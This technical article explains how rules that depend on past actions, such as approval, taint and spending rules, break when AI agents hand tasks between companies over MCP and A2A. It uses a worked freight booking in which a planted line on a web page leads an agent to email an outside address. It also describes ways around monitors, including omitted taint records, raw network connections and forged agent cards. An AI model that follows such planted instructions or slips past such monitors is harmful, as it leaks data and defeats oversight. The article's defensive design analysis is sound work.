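# Carrying action history and taint between organizations in agent and tool protocols

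## Rules about past actions, and what happens when a task changes hands

Companies now give AI agents whole tasks, such as buying parts or arranging transport, and the agents pass some of the work to software that other companies run. Some of the rules that limit an agent are *history-dependent rules*, meaning that whether they permit a request depends on earlier actions in the same task. An example is "Send nothing outside after reading confidential data", because nobody can tell from the outgoing message alone whether the rule permits it. The task's *action history* is the record of what the agent has read, called and spent so far, and of what people have approved. This history is usually available inside one company, but most of it is not passed on at a *hand-over*, the point where a task or its data moves from one organization's system to another's. A history-dependent rule can then fail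 even without an attack or a software fault.

### Agents, tool servers and two protocols

An agent is a program that lets a language model choose the next action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, and the model returns either plain text or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the program makes it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. The program decides whether to make each requested call, so it is the natural place for a check. Everything the agent reads stays in the conversation, so a sentence from a web page read at step two can still influence the action at step nine.

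A tool server is a program that offers agents functions to call and data to read, such as a customer database search or a form for booking a truck. It may run on the user's laptop, or another company may run it remotely. The server receives little more than the name of a function and some arguments.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common way for an agent to reach such servers. The application that contains the agent, called the "host", opens a separate client for each server it uses. Under the isolation principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. The version of July 28, 2026 dropped protocol sessions, so every request stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it. The main software kits are downloaded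 nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 servers in the company's directory. The next version is planned for March 2027, according to the project's roadmap, which its maintainers last updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the common way for one agent to give a task to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists more than 150 supporting organizations and production use in supply chains and finance. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a restaurant's agent that reads the stock system through MCP, then uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents to source an ingredient. A supplier's agent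 may take several turns, suggest a substitute or call its own tools, and the restaurant's agent sees none of these inner workings. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (2026), it gets a card describing the supplier's agent, a task number and the states the task passes through. The A2A specification lists this opacity among its guiding principles. It is sensible for companies that bargain with each other, but it means neither side knows most of what the other has done.

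### Rules that keep a state

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a forbidden one. The device is a *security automaton*. The monitor holds a state, which is a short summary of the past. At each action it looks up the state and the action together, and either moves to a next state or, where the automaton has no move, refuses. Schneider's own example has two states and bars every "Send" after a "FileRead". A third state makes room for a person who may release a single message:

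| State | Agent reads confidential data | Agent sends a message outside | Person releases one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | go to "Data read" | allow, stay | stay |
| Data read | stay | refuse | go to "One released" |
| One released | go to "Data read" | allow, go to "Data read" | stay |

An agent might read a contract, try to email a summary, obtain a release from its user and then try twice more. The monitor would refuse the first email, allow the second and refuse the third, even if all three were identical. Reading more confidential data cancels an unused release, because the user had not seen what the new data would add.

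The automaton has a set of states Q, a set of starting states Q₀, a set of inputs I (here, the actions) and a transition function δ : Q × I → 2^Q, which gives the set of possible next states for each state and input. The monitor keeps a current set Q′, which starts as Q₀. On input s, it replaces Q′ with the union of δ(q, s) over all q in Q′. If the result is empty, the monitor rejects the input. The "refuse" cell in the table is the only one where δ gives the empty set.

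A monitor has a record only of the steps so far, so it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation shows at some definite step and which no later step can repair. "The carrier must confirm within 24 hours" is a safety property, but "the carrier must eventually confirm" is not, because a confirmation might always still come. A monitor also cannot control information flow exactly. Whether a message gives away a secret depends on what the agent would have sent had the secret been different, and the monitor has a record only of the run that happened. Practical monitors therefore enforce a cruder rule that implies the intended one. For example, "No Send after FileRead" prevents leaks from files, but it also blocks every harmless message after a file is read.

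Many of the checks now used on agents keep no state. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case of what these checks miss. A purchasing agent with a limit of $100 per purchase and $250 per day makes three purchases of $90. Each purchase is within its limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) put 500 individually valid payment requests through two approval engines with identical scoring. The engine without memory approved all 500, while the one with memory approved 2, began escalating after 3 actions and refused outright after 11. Fernandez built the workload to expose this gap, so the ratio means little, but adjusting the scores can't give any engine without memory the information it lacks.

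An agent's action history also needs the right scope. An earlier version of Fernandez's engine counted an agent's activity across all contexts, so a burst of harmless work in one context could trigger refusals in an unrelated one. A freight broker with fifty clients needs at least fifty separate histories.

### Taint

*Taint* is a mark on data, or on an agent's whole working context, showing that an untrusted or confidential source has influenced it. A *label* is the machine-readable form of that mark.

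Untrusted taint guards against prompt injection, in which outsiders write instructions for the agent into content it will read. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. If the system marks that email as untrusted, the policy can bar the agent from sending anything to an external address while the email is in its context, even if the email has fooled the model. Confidential taint marks content that only certain readers may see and guards against it leaving the company.

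When data with different labels is mixed, the result takes the stricter label. Trust commonly has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with the order T ⊑ U, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out. One untrusted sentence therefore makes a whole summary untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers, and only readers on both lists may read the mixed data. For example, if a document for the buyer and the broker is merged with one for the buyer and the auditor, only the buyer may read the result.

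The two kinds of taint are independent. In Costa and colleagues' example, a corporate database returns confidential, trusted data and a public web search returns public, untrusted data. An agent that consults both ends up with the worst of the four combinations, because it holds confidential data and may be following an attacker's instructions. The restrictions on a context only increase as the agent reads, so the agent is soon allowed to do very little. There must therefore be a way to remove a confidentiality label. An authorized decision to do so is called *declassification*, and the matching decision for untrusted data is called *endorsement*. The person who releases one message in the table above is declassifying it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* also assumes that the tools are trustworthy, which is reasonable inside one company but much less so when a tool belongs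 to another company.

### Signatures, tokens and trust domains

A company that receives a statement about the past needs to know who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. A *digital signature* lets the company check both. The signer creates the signature with a private key that nobody else has, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature.

A *message authentication code* (MAC) does a similar job with a single shared key, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. The internet standard *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones et al., 2015) states that a valid MAC therefore shows only that the message came from one of the parties who hold the key, so it cannot prove the origin to a third party. Suppose a manufacturer and its broker share such a key, and the manufacturer uses it to compute a MAC for the note "a manager approved this booking". The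 broker can tell that the note came from the manufacturer because it knows it did not write the note itself. A carrier cannot tell, even with a copy of the key, because the broker could have produced the same MAC.

Neither device guarantees that a statement is true. Signing each event in a list also doesn't show whether someone left an event off, and such *omission* is harder to prevent than forgery.

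A signed statement usually travels in a JSON Web Token (JWT), which has a header that names the algorithm, a payload of claims, and a signature over both. The three parts are encoded as text and separated by periods. One sample in the standard contains the issuer "joe", an expiry time, and a claim that amounts to administrator rights. Tokens like this are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who holds one can read it. A token described as "signed" may also carry a MAC instead of a signature, as this sample does, and the algorithm named in the header shows which it uses. A token can carry a *history claim*, a statement by a named party about earlier actions, as easily as it carries an identity.

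Deciding which keys to trust is an administrative task. Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026), in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, a working draft for internet standards, define a *trust domain* as a logical grouping of systems with common security controls and policies. An issuer hands out certificates and tokens under the domain's authority, and one company may run several domains. The "security context" that accompanies a request may include what processing has already happened, but this context typically matters only inside the system. For a call to another domain, a token service exchanges internal information for a token that the other domain's token service can accept.

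### A freight booking across three companies

A manufacturer needs to move twenty pallets of pumps from Turin to Rotterdam. Its buying agent will hand the transport to a freight broker's agent over A2A, and the broker's agent will call a carrier's MCP server, which has one tool for booking and another for sending messages. Each company is its own trust domain. The manufacturer has three rules:

- The approval rule: a booking above €5,000 needs a person's approval.
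- The taint rule: no outside message after untrusted content, and no price-list data to the carrier.
- The spending rule: at most €10,000 for the task.

"Outside" here means any address that doesn't belong to one of the three companies; otherwise the hand-over itself would break the taint rule. Suppose the broker has agreed to all three rules and loaded them into its own monitor, which makes the case as favorable as possible.

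The buying agent orders export crates for €4,200. It opens the confidential price list, which holds the rates that rival carriers have agreed with the manufacturer, and finds a rate of €4,800 for this route. Then it reads a public web page about terminal opening hours. Somebody has added a line to the page asking for a copy of every delivery confirmation to be sent to an email address, and the agent copies both the hours and this line into its notes. The manufacturer's monitor compares the expected €4,800 with the €5,000 threshold and finds that no approval is needed. The task goes to the broker with the notes, the expected price, the €10,000 limit and the words "approval check passed".

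The broker's agent finds that the ordinary trucks are full and the only one left costs €6,300. It tries to bargain by mentioning the rival's €4,800 in its request to the carrier, but this fails and it books at €6,300. It then uses the carrier's message tool to send a confirmation to the address in the notes.

| Rule | Manufacturer's monitor | Broker's monitor | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | €4,800 expected: pass | €6,300, client reports "approval check passed": pass | €6,300 booked, no person asked |
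| Taint, messages | untrusted page read, no outside message: pass | outside message, no untrusted content on record: pass | outside message after untrusted content |
| Taint, price list | list read, nothing sent to the carrier: pass | unlabelled figure sent to the carrier: pass | rival's rate reaches the carrier |
| Spending | €4,200 spent, €4,800 expected: pass | €6,300 spent: pass | €10,500 spent |

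The carrier's monitor sees a known customer book a truck and send a message, and passes both.

A similar approval failure can occur in insurance. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that requires a manager's review for any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. A check finds $210,000 in losses and passes the account. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, and the insurer issues an automatic quote with losses at $285,000. The rule was checked before the total was final, and the step that had the final total did not have the rule. These are worked illustrations, not measured incidents, but the freight case has the same structure, with the two steps split between companies. Running the check last fixes the problem for a single quantity in a single workflow. In the freight case, the last step takes place between the broker and the carrier, where the manufacturer runs nothing that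 could perform the check.

The manufacturer's and broker's monitors each enforce a €10,000 limit on a different program, so together they allow €20,000 of spending. Schneider's result that monitors working in tandem enforce all their rules together doesn't prevent this, because it concerns monitors on one program. Fixed shares, such as €4,500 for the manufacturer and €5,500 for the broker, would keep the total within €10,000 without any exchange of history. But they would also block a task with €2,000 of crates and €6,300 of freight, which totals only €8,300. Schneider describes this drawback in general terms: a stricter rule enforces the looser one, but may also forbid harmless runs.

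To apply the taint rule, the broker could treat every incoming task as untrusted, but its agent could then send no outside messages for any client, including those it needs to send to warehouses and consignees. A better monitor would recognize the data itself. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that does this across a fleet of agents. It records a phone number when a contacts lookup returns it, and can recognize the same number later in another agent's email. The system does not rely on an agent's word alone for where a value came from. But its *provenance*, the record of where data came from and which steps produced it, has gaps wherever the system cannot observe the data passing. The manufacturer cannot observe what passes between the broker and the carrier, and the €4,800 went through there as an ordinary number in a line of text.

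## Working out which facts about the past must travel

In the freight booking, the manufacturer's agent told the broker "approval check passed". This could have meant that a manager had agreed to pay for an expensive truck, or that the expected price was €4,800 and didn't need a manager's approval. The second was true, and the broker had no way to tell which. The difference wouldn't matter for a booking at €4,900, but it determines whether the truck at €6,300 was approved.

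This suggests a test for what the manufacturer must send, which compares two histories the task could have had by the hand-over. If the rules allow some later request after one history and forbid it after the other, the broker needs a way to distinguish them. Otherwise, the same message will do for both. *Cordon* (2026), a paper on controlling the side effects of agents' tool calls, makes the first part of this argument, that a mechanism that can't distinguish a valid history from a violating one can't reliably decide whether to allow the action.

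Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) quantify this test in *Dude, Where's My State?*, which studies what a long-running agent must remember from its earlier steps. Let F(x, u) be the correct output after history x and later inputs u. Two histories x and x′ are *continuation-equivalent* if F(x, u) = F(x′, u) for every u that can still arrive. Equivalent histories form a group, and with N groups the least information that must pass to the remaining steps is log₂ N bits. In their example, an agent has investigated a time-zone bug in one of six ways and now only has to name the file to edit and the kind of date to return. The six histories lead to only four different answers, so 2 bits are enough, whatever else the agent read.

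The same count works for the freight. Suppose that amounts are in whole euros and that nobody can cancel a purchase. The three rules then depend on four facts:

- whether a person has approved a booking above €5,000
- whether the agent has read untrusted content
- whether the expected price comes from the confidential list
- how much the task has spent, from €0 to €10,000

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 10,001 = 80,008 combinations. Approval stops mattering once €5,000 or less remains, so merging the combinations that differ only in approval below that point leaves 4 × (2 × 5,000 + 5,001) = 60,004 groups. The base-2 logarithm of 60,004 is about 15.9, so 16 bits, or two bytes, would carry everything needed to apply the three rules.

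Two bytes is the minimum for a fixed set of rules and possible later requests, so a new rule can change the groups. If the manufacturer also limited each task to three suppliers, the number of suppliers so far would have to travel too. If the broker only had to book one more truck at a fixed €6,300, a single bit could replace the amount spent. A real message also needs a task number and a signature, but extra length doesn't make up for a missing fact. In one of Mehrotra and colleagues' experiments, four models had to recall earlier results that the test program had removed from the prompt. They got 11.3% of these steps right on average. Putting the correct result back raised this to 100%, while an irrelevant value of the same length gave 0%.

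### Four things the manufacturer could send

The manufacturer could send its full log, its monitor's current state, a label on each piece of data, or a yes-or-no answer each time the broker asks about a request.

| What travels | Size | What the broker learns | Rules the broker can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | hundreds of bytes per step, growing with the task | suppliers, web pages, price checks, times | its own and the manufacturer's |
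| Monitor's state | two bytes in this case | the amount spent and three yes-or-no facts | those that depend on the same facts |
| Labels | a few bytes per piece of data | which data are confidential or untrusted | those on where data may go |
| Yes-or-no answer | one bit per request | little from any one answer | none of its own |

The log is the most useful to the broker. Suppose the broker treats emails from suppliers as untrusted and the manufacturer does not. If the log lists each email, the broker can apply its own definition, whereas a state of "untrusted content: no" depends on the manufacturer's definition.

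The manufacturer gives up some secrecy by doing this. *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026), a draft standard that expired in August, proposes one signed record per step. Each record discloses which agent acted, what kind of action it took and when. It can carry a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the data, instead of the data itself. A hash protects a long contract well but a price badly, because the broker could hash every whole-euro amount up to €10,000 and see which one matches. Hashes also can't be added up, so a broker that doesn't try to recover the prices can't calculate total spending.

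The monitor's state is compact, but only a monitor with the same table of states can interpret "Data read". The manufacturer can instead send the limits that the state implies, such as no outside messages in this task and at most €5,800 in further spending. The broker can then enforce these limits without knowing the manufacturer's rules or what the agent read. Research on *usage control* takes a similar approach, attaching conditions to data that limit what a recipient may do with it later. This works only if the recipient's system enforces the conditions.

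For the price list, labeling each figure works better than marking the whole task as containing price-list data. With only the task-level mark, a broker would have to stop every message to the carrier, including the booking.

A yes-or-no answer discloses the least per question. For example, the broker asks whether the task may spend another €6,300, and the manufacturer answers no. The manufacturer has to be reachable for every such question, and the broker can still combine the answers. By halving the range each time, it can find the exact remaining budget in 14 questions.

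The broker also cannot keep an answer such as "under the limit" up to date as a task continues. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) gives the condition that a usable summary must meet. If two histories w and w′ have the same summary, they must still have the same summary after any further event a (α(w) = α(w′) ⇒ α(wa) = α(w′a), where α(w) is the summary of w). "Under the limit" fails this condition. It describes both a task that has spent €4,200 and one that has spent €9,000, but a further €4,800 brings the first to €9,000, which is still under the limit, and the second to €13,800, which is over it. The amount spent meets the condition, because the broker can always add the next purchase to it.

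Fong also ranks rules by how much a monitor must remember. A limit on a single purchase needs no memory. Many rules need only the set of events that have occurred, without their order. These include every rule of the form "b is forbidden once a has happened", such as "no Send after FileRead". They also include the *Chinese Wall* rule, which bars a consultant who has seen one client's files from seeing a competitor's. The *low-water-mark* rule, an early relative of taint, also needs only a set. It lowers a program's trust level whenever the program reads something less trustworthy.

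When a person can approve the release of a single message, the history must record the order of events. An agent that reads confidential data and then obtains a release may send one message, but it may send none if it obtained the release before reading. Both histories contain the same set of events. A set also omits repeated events, so two identical €3,000 bookings appear as one unless each has its own number.

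### Who gains from a false history

All of this assumes that the sender tells the truth. Whether a false history pays, and which kind, depends on the rule. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that records an agent's events and checks each action against written rules before it runs. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language in which any fact that isn't on record counts as false. Two of the freight rules would look roughly like this, with ":-" read as "if":

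```
Deny(a) :- Booking(a), Above5000(a), not Approved(a).
Deny(a) :- OutsideMessage(a), Tainted(a).
```

The monitor wrongly refuses a booking if the approval is missing from the record, and wrongly allows a message if the taint is missing. A party that wants more freedom than the rules allow will therefore invent approvals and hide taint.

An approval permits an action, so the threat is forgery, and the approver's signature protects against it. The manager signs a statement that names the task, the route and a ceiling of, say, €6,500, and the broker checks the signature with the manager's public key. The statement can pass through any number of agents, since none of them has the private key needed to forge it. The signature must be the approver's. The note "Approval check passed" came from the agent that wanted the booking, and that agent's signature would have proved only who wrote the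 note. Nennemann's draft likewise forbids receivers to treat a record of past steps as permission for the next one.

The approval must also be limited to one task, or an agent could reuse it elsewhere. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a medical research system whose agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a drug database. FORGE accepted an approval only in the session that had obtained it, so every new delegation needed a fresh one. Over 15 runs, it blocked 40 queries. The agents asked for approval and tried again, and all 15 final answers were correct, as they had been without FORGE. The average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. Approvals that a manager can withdraw are harder to handle, because an agent can present the approval without disclosing the withdrawal. A short expiry time limits how long an agent can keep using a withdrawn approval.

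Because a taint forbids something, the threat is that an agent will omit it. Suppose the buying agent signs a record of every step, then sends the broker the records for the crates and the price list but not the one for the web page. Every signature is valid, and the broker receives exactly what an honest agent would have sent in a task without a web page, so no check of those records can reveal the omission. Nennemann concedes that an agent can leave out earlier steps that influenced its output, and that no mechanism can force it to declare them all. Numbering the records would expose a withheld record, but not an event that the agent never recorded.

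A sender can omit a relevant event without bad intent. In an experiment in *RelLedger* (2026), an agent had to decide whether to enter an unusual login, which someone had dismissed without an account review, in a record shared with other agents. The agent wrote the entry in all three runs when the customer history it saw was warm, but in only one of three when the history was strained. The recipients then reviewed the account in two of the warm runs and none of the strained ones. When the experimenters forced the entry, the recipients reviewed the account every time. Three runs per condition is a tiny sample, but a taint rule is weak if it relies on the sender to choose what to report, even if the sender is honest.

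A spending limit depends on a total, which is wrong if a single item is missing. Sellers can sign their receipts to stop a buyer from altering an amount, but the buyer's agent can still leave a receipt out. The total is reliable only if every purchase passes through one point that counts it, such as a single payment account. Separate counters don't cap a shared total, even if each works correctly. Fernandez let several agents make the same kind of request on one resource, with a separate count for each agent. Each agent got two approvals before the engine intervened, so N agents got exactly 2N approvals.

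### Reversing the default

One remedy for omission is to treat every incoming context as tainted unless a trusted party signs a statement that it is clean. The taint rule then works like the approval rule:

```
Allow(a) :- OutsideMessage(a), SignedClean(a).
```

The monitor blocks any outside message that this rule doesn't allow. Leaving something out no longer helps the sender, because the broker's agent can't send the message without the statement. The sender would have to forge the statement, which the signature prevents.

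The idea of turning "this has not happened" into something a program can hold is over twenty years old and comes from research on *mobile code*, programs that a computer downloads and runs without fully trusting them. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998), in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, kept a selective history of each program's requests and used it to judge the next one. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, instead tracked which pieces of code had run. Java and Microsoft's .NET at the time examined only the *stack*, the chain of functions that have not yet finished, so they missed code that had already returned. In one of Abadi and Fournet's examples, a trusted program calls an untrusted plug-in to get the name of a temporary file. The plug-in returns the path of the password file and finishes, and the program then deletes the password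 file. An agent makes much the same mistake when it reads a planted instruction on a web page and acts on it several steps later.

Abadi and Fournet give each piece of code a fixed set of rights, based mainly on where it came from. The system also keeps a set of current rights, and whenever code runs it replaces them with the intersection:

current rights := current rights ∩ rights of the code that runs

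Once the plug-in has run, the trusted program can't delete the password file unless it explicitly restores its right to do so. A Chinese Wall works the same way. A program starts with the right to run code from company A and the right to run code from company B. Code from A has only the A right, so running it removes the program's B right. If the program still has the B right, it hasn't run any code from A, and no log is needed to prove it.

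This proof works only because the system updates the rights itself whenever control passes from one piece of code to another, and because the security policy can forbid the program to restore the A or B right once it has lost it. A signed statement has neither feature. An agent could obtain a "clean" statement at 10:00, read the web page at 10:05 and present the statement at 10:10 with a valid signature. The signer therefore has to issue the statement at the moment of the hand-over and for the exact notes that the agent is passing on.

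The signer must also be in a position to know what the agent did. If the buying agent signs, the broker is still trusting the agent's own account. A better signer is a *mediator*, a gateway or runtime separate from the agent that handles all its calls and keeps the history itself. According to Palumbo and colleagues, such a mediator's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and faithfully records events and their dependencies. Recording too many dependencies only causes extra blocking, but missing one means the rules are checked against an incomplete history. FORGE itself covers only the calls it hooks into, so an agent can bypass it by opening a raw network connection.

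In the freight case, the manufacturer's gateway might sign the statement "no untrusted content in this task". The statement would be false if an employee had copied the terminal's opening hours, including the planted line, from a browser into the agent's chat window, and neither the gateway nor the broker would detect the error. The broker now has to assume that everything passed through the gateway, instead of assuming that the agent reported everything. That is usually safer, because text on a web page can persuade an agent to leave something out but can't do the same to a gateway. But the manufacturer runs the gateway, and could make it sign a false statement if it wanted the truck badly enough.

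Reversing the default also blocks legitimate work. Under Abadi and Fournet's scheme, as Banerjee and Naumann put it, permissions after a piece of code has run are at most those before. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann object that the scheme, though safe, may stop properly authorized code. Abadi and Fournet provide an exception, "Accept", which lets trusted code check an untrusted result and restore some of the lost rights. Accept resembles endorsement, and somebody has to take responsibility for each use.

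Palumbo and colleagues measured the cost for agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with attacks planted in the tool results. All three of the setups below also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of results:

| Policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential action once the context holds untrusted content | 33.2% | 0.6% |
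| Check where each action and its arguments came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, so the gap between the two monitored policies is more informative than their absolute levels. A broker that treats every context without a certificate as tainted applies something like the 33.2% policy to those clients, even when their agents have read nothing untrusted. Checking individual arguments recovers about half of the lost tasks, but requires the broker to know where each argument came from.

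### When a task splits and rejoins

Agents often run parts of a task in parallel and combine the results. Taint labels merge by union, so the combined context carries every mark from every branch. Rights merge by intersection. In Abadi and Fournet's scheme, a new thread starts with its parent's rights, and when two threads join, the system keeps only the rights they share. The two rules are equivalent because adding a restriction removes a right. A "clean" statement behaves like a right, so the combined context is clean only if every branch was.

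Spending totals are harder to merge than sets, because adding them counts shared spending twice, while a union counts shared items only once. Suppose the manufacturer spends €4,200 on crates and then splits the task into two branches. One branch spends another €3,000 and reports a running total of €7,200. The other spends another €2,000 and reports €6,200. Adding the reports gives €13,400, which exceeds the €10,000 limit, but the true total is €7,200 + €6,200 − €4,200 = €9,200. Each branch should therefore report only what it has spent since the split, or give every purchase a unique number so that the receiver can remove duplicates.

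Simultaneous actions can exceed a spending limit even when every sum of past spending is correct. Suppose the manufacturer has spent nothing and asks two brokers at once to book a truck, each under the €10,000 limit. Each broker finds a truck for €6,000, and both bookings pass the check, although together they total €12,000. Neither broker has lied or omitted anything, since neither booking was in the other's past.

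Sub-budgets prevent this without coordination. If the first broker may spend €6,000 and the second €4,000, the second must refuse its €6,000 truck. In general, if branches have limits b₁ to bₙ with b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B, and each branch keeps to its own limit, their combined spending stays within B even when they act in parallel. (A later section covers limits carried inside a token.) The drawback is unused allowance, as with the fixed shares for the manufacturer and the broker, and it grows with the number of branches. With ten equal shares of €1,000, for example, no branch could book a €4,800 truck.

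The alternative is a single counter from which each broker reserves money before it books. The first reservation of €6,000 leaves €4,000, so the second fails. No allowance goes unused in a branch that doesn't need it, but every booking has to wait for a reply, and bookings stop when the counter is unreachable. The two approaches can also be combined, with brokers starting with sub-budgets and returning what they don't use.

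Work on *decentralized monitoring* studies how several monitors, each with a partial record, can check one rule together. In *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004), each process checks rules about the past against the latest information it has about the others. *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014) presents a method that lets local monitors detect violations of any *regular* rule, meaning one that a finite number of states can express, with few messages and no central observer. The €10,000 limit, counted in whole euros, is such a rule. But the method doesn't hold up events while the monitors exchange messages, so both trucks could be booked before any monitor had added up the €12,000.

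Most of this work also assumes that monitors cooperate. El-Hokayem and Falcone (2018), in *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications*, describe a data structure that lets separate monitors follow one automaton and eventually agree on its state, provided that no monitor is malicious and no message is lost. These conditions are reasonable inside one company, but when a manufacturer, a broker and a carrier each run their own monitor, each has an interest in the result. *Decentralized RV with Gaps Using PTE* does address systems of several agents in which monitors miss some events, and notes that there is little other work on the problem. A deliberate gap is worse than one left by a faulty sensor, because a company will leave out exactly the event that would have blocked its request.

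## What MCP and A2A carry today

The manufacturer's three rules depend on four facts, none of which has a standard field in A2A or MCP. Both protocols have open fields, where two companies can put any data in a format they agree on. A history claim in such a field is more or less useful depending on whether the receiver has to read it and who could have written it.

### The message to the broker

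The buying agent hands over the freight in an A2A *message*. A message consists of *parts*, each holding text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The notes, the expected price and the words "approval check passed" all travel as text. Version 1.0 of the A2A specification offers these fields besides:

| Field | Contents | What it shows about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | a number from the agent that receives the task | which messages belong to the task on that agent |
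| Context number | a number that groups tasks and messages | that they belong to one conversation |
| Referenced tasks | numbers of other tasks | that the sender thinks they are relevant |
| Task history | messages between the two agents | part of a conversation both already had |
| Artifact | an output of the task | the result, with no standard field for its sources |
| Metadata | any values, under any names | whatever the sender writes |

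The task number covers only one hand-over, because the receiving agent generates it and a client can't propose its own number for a new task. If the broker passed the customs papers to another company's agent over A2A, that agent would generate a different number. The companies would then have no common number for the whole job unless they agreed to put one in the metadata.

References to earlier tasks help when a client returns to the same agent, for example to ask for "the same truck as last month". A reference to the crate order wouldn't help the broker, because the buying agent placed that order with the supplier. The broker has no task under that number and no right to look it up in the supplier's system.

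The history field holds messages but not tool calls. The broker's agent returns it to the manufacturer as part of the task's status, while the facts about the web page and the crates need to go from the manufacturer to the broker. The history can also be incomplete, because the agent that runs the task decides which messages to keep and can return fewer than the client asks for. The specification forbids relying on messages to deliver critical information, since a client that loses its connection can miss some of them.

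All this follows from A2A's principle of opacity, under which a company may share its history but doesn't have to. Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) describes coordinating agents that had to share earlier conversation with specialist agents that kept no memory. The agents ran as separate services with no common infrastructure, so the development team put the context in the A2A messages. A receiving agent can then understand a follow-up question, but it has only the history that the sender chose to include.

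### Extensions that the receiver may ignore

Metadata can accompany a whole message or a single part. The second suits taint better, because the manufacturer could mark the terminal notes and the expected price separately:

```json
"parts": [
  {"text": "Book 20 pallets, Turin to Rotterdam."},
  {"text": "Expected price: €4,800.",
   "metadata": {"readers": ["manufacturer", "broker"]}},
  {"text": "Terminal hours and delivery notes: ...",
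   "metadata": {"trusted": false}}
]
```

The names "readers" and "trusted" are made up, so a broker's software would not normally look for them. Agents and clients can agree on such names through an A2A *extension*, a published format with its own identifier. An agent lists the extensions it supports in its *agent card*, the public file that describes its skills, address and login requirements. The client lists the ones it wants to use in a request header. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the mechanism with a small sample that adds timestamps to messages and artifacts.

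Only the receiving agent can make an extension compulsory. If the broker's card marks a history extension as required, the broker's agent must refuse clients that don't declare support for it. When a client such as the manufacturer asks for an extension that the agent doesn't support and the card doesn't require, the agent should ignore the extension and continue the task. The manufacturer could therefore send a valid taint mark, receive a normal task in return, and never learn that the broker's monitor hadn't read the mark. To prevent this, the manufacturer's software has to check the card first and withhold the task if the card doesn't list the extension.

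An individual draft at the IETF, which develops most internet standards, would add usage control to A2A as an extension. The sender signs an envelope that states what the recipient may use the contents for and when that permission expires. The recipient's software must reject replayed envelopes and enforce the stated purpose. An envelope for the price list could allow only "comparing quotes", which would rule out quoting a rival's rate to the carrier. This handles half of the taint rule if the broker's software complies. The envelope covers only its own contents, so it would not disclose the untrusted page unless the manufacturer added that information.

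### What a signed agent card proves

Version 1.0 also specifies how to sign an agent card. The publisher removes the signature field and any unset default values, then writes the rest in a fixed order and spacing, so the same contents always produce the same bytes. The publisher signs those bytes, and a client reproduces them to check the signature.

This protects the manufacturer against a fake broker. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the second part of the builder's guide, describes an attack called shadowing, in which a copy of a trusted card differs only in the address where clients should send their work. Changing the address breaks the signature. But signing is optional, and a valid signature shows only that the holder of some key published the card. The signature can include the web address of the key that verifies it, so an attacker could sign the fake card with a new key and give that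 key's address. The client must therefore check separately whether the key belongs to a company the manufacturer wants to deal with.

The card is no evidence of what an agent has done, because the broker publishes it before the manufacturer's task exists and every client gets the same public version. It also describes the broker, while the history that matters at the hand-over is the buying agent's. The buying agent is the client, so it doesn't need a card. The broker identifies it by its login credentials, which don't show which pages it has read.

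### Asking for an approval during a task

A2A is better at obtaining a new approval than at describing an earlier one. An agent that needs a credential or a person's consent can move its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explain what it needs. The client may answer, negotiate or refuse. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request upward. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the request can reach a person through a chain of tasks paused in this way.

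The broker's agent could have paused when it found the €6,300 truck. The buying agent would then have forwarded the request to a manager, who would have seen the real price, so the missing history wouldn't have mattered. The broker's agent didn't pause, because its notes already contained "approval check passed".

Even with a pause, the two companies would have to settle the scope, format, validity and withdrawal of whatever authorization comes back, because the current draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves these open. As Ghumare notes, the draft does forbid an agent from treating the paused state itself as permission, and from assuming that a credential from one interruption covers later messages in the same task.

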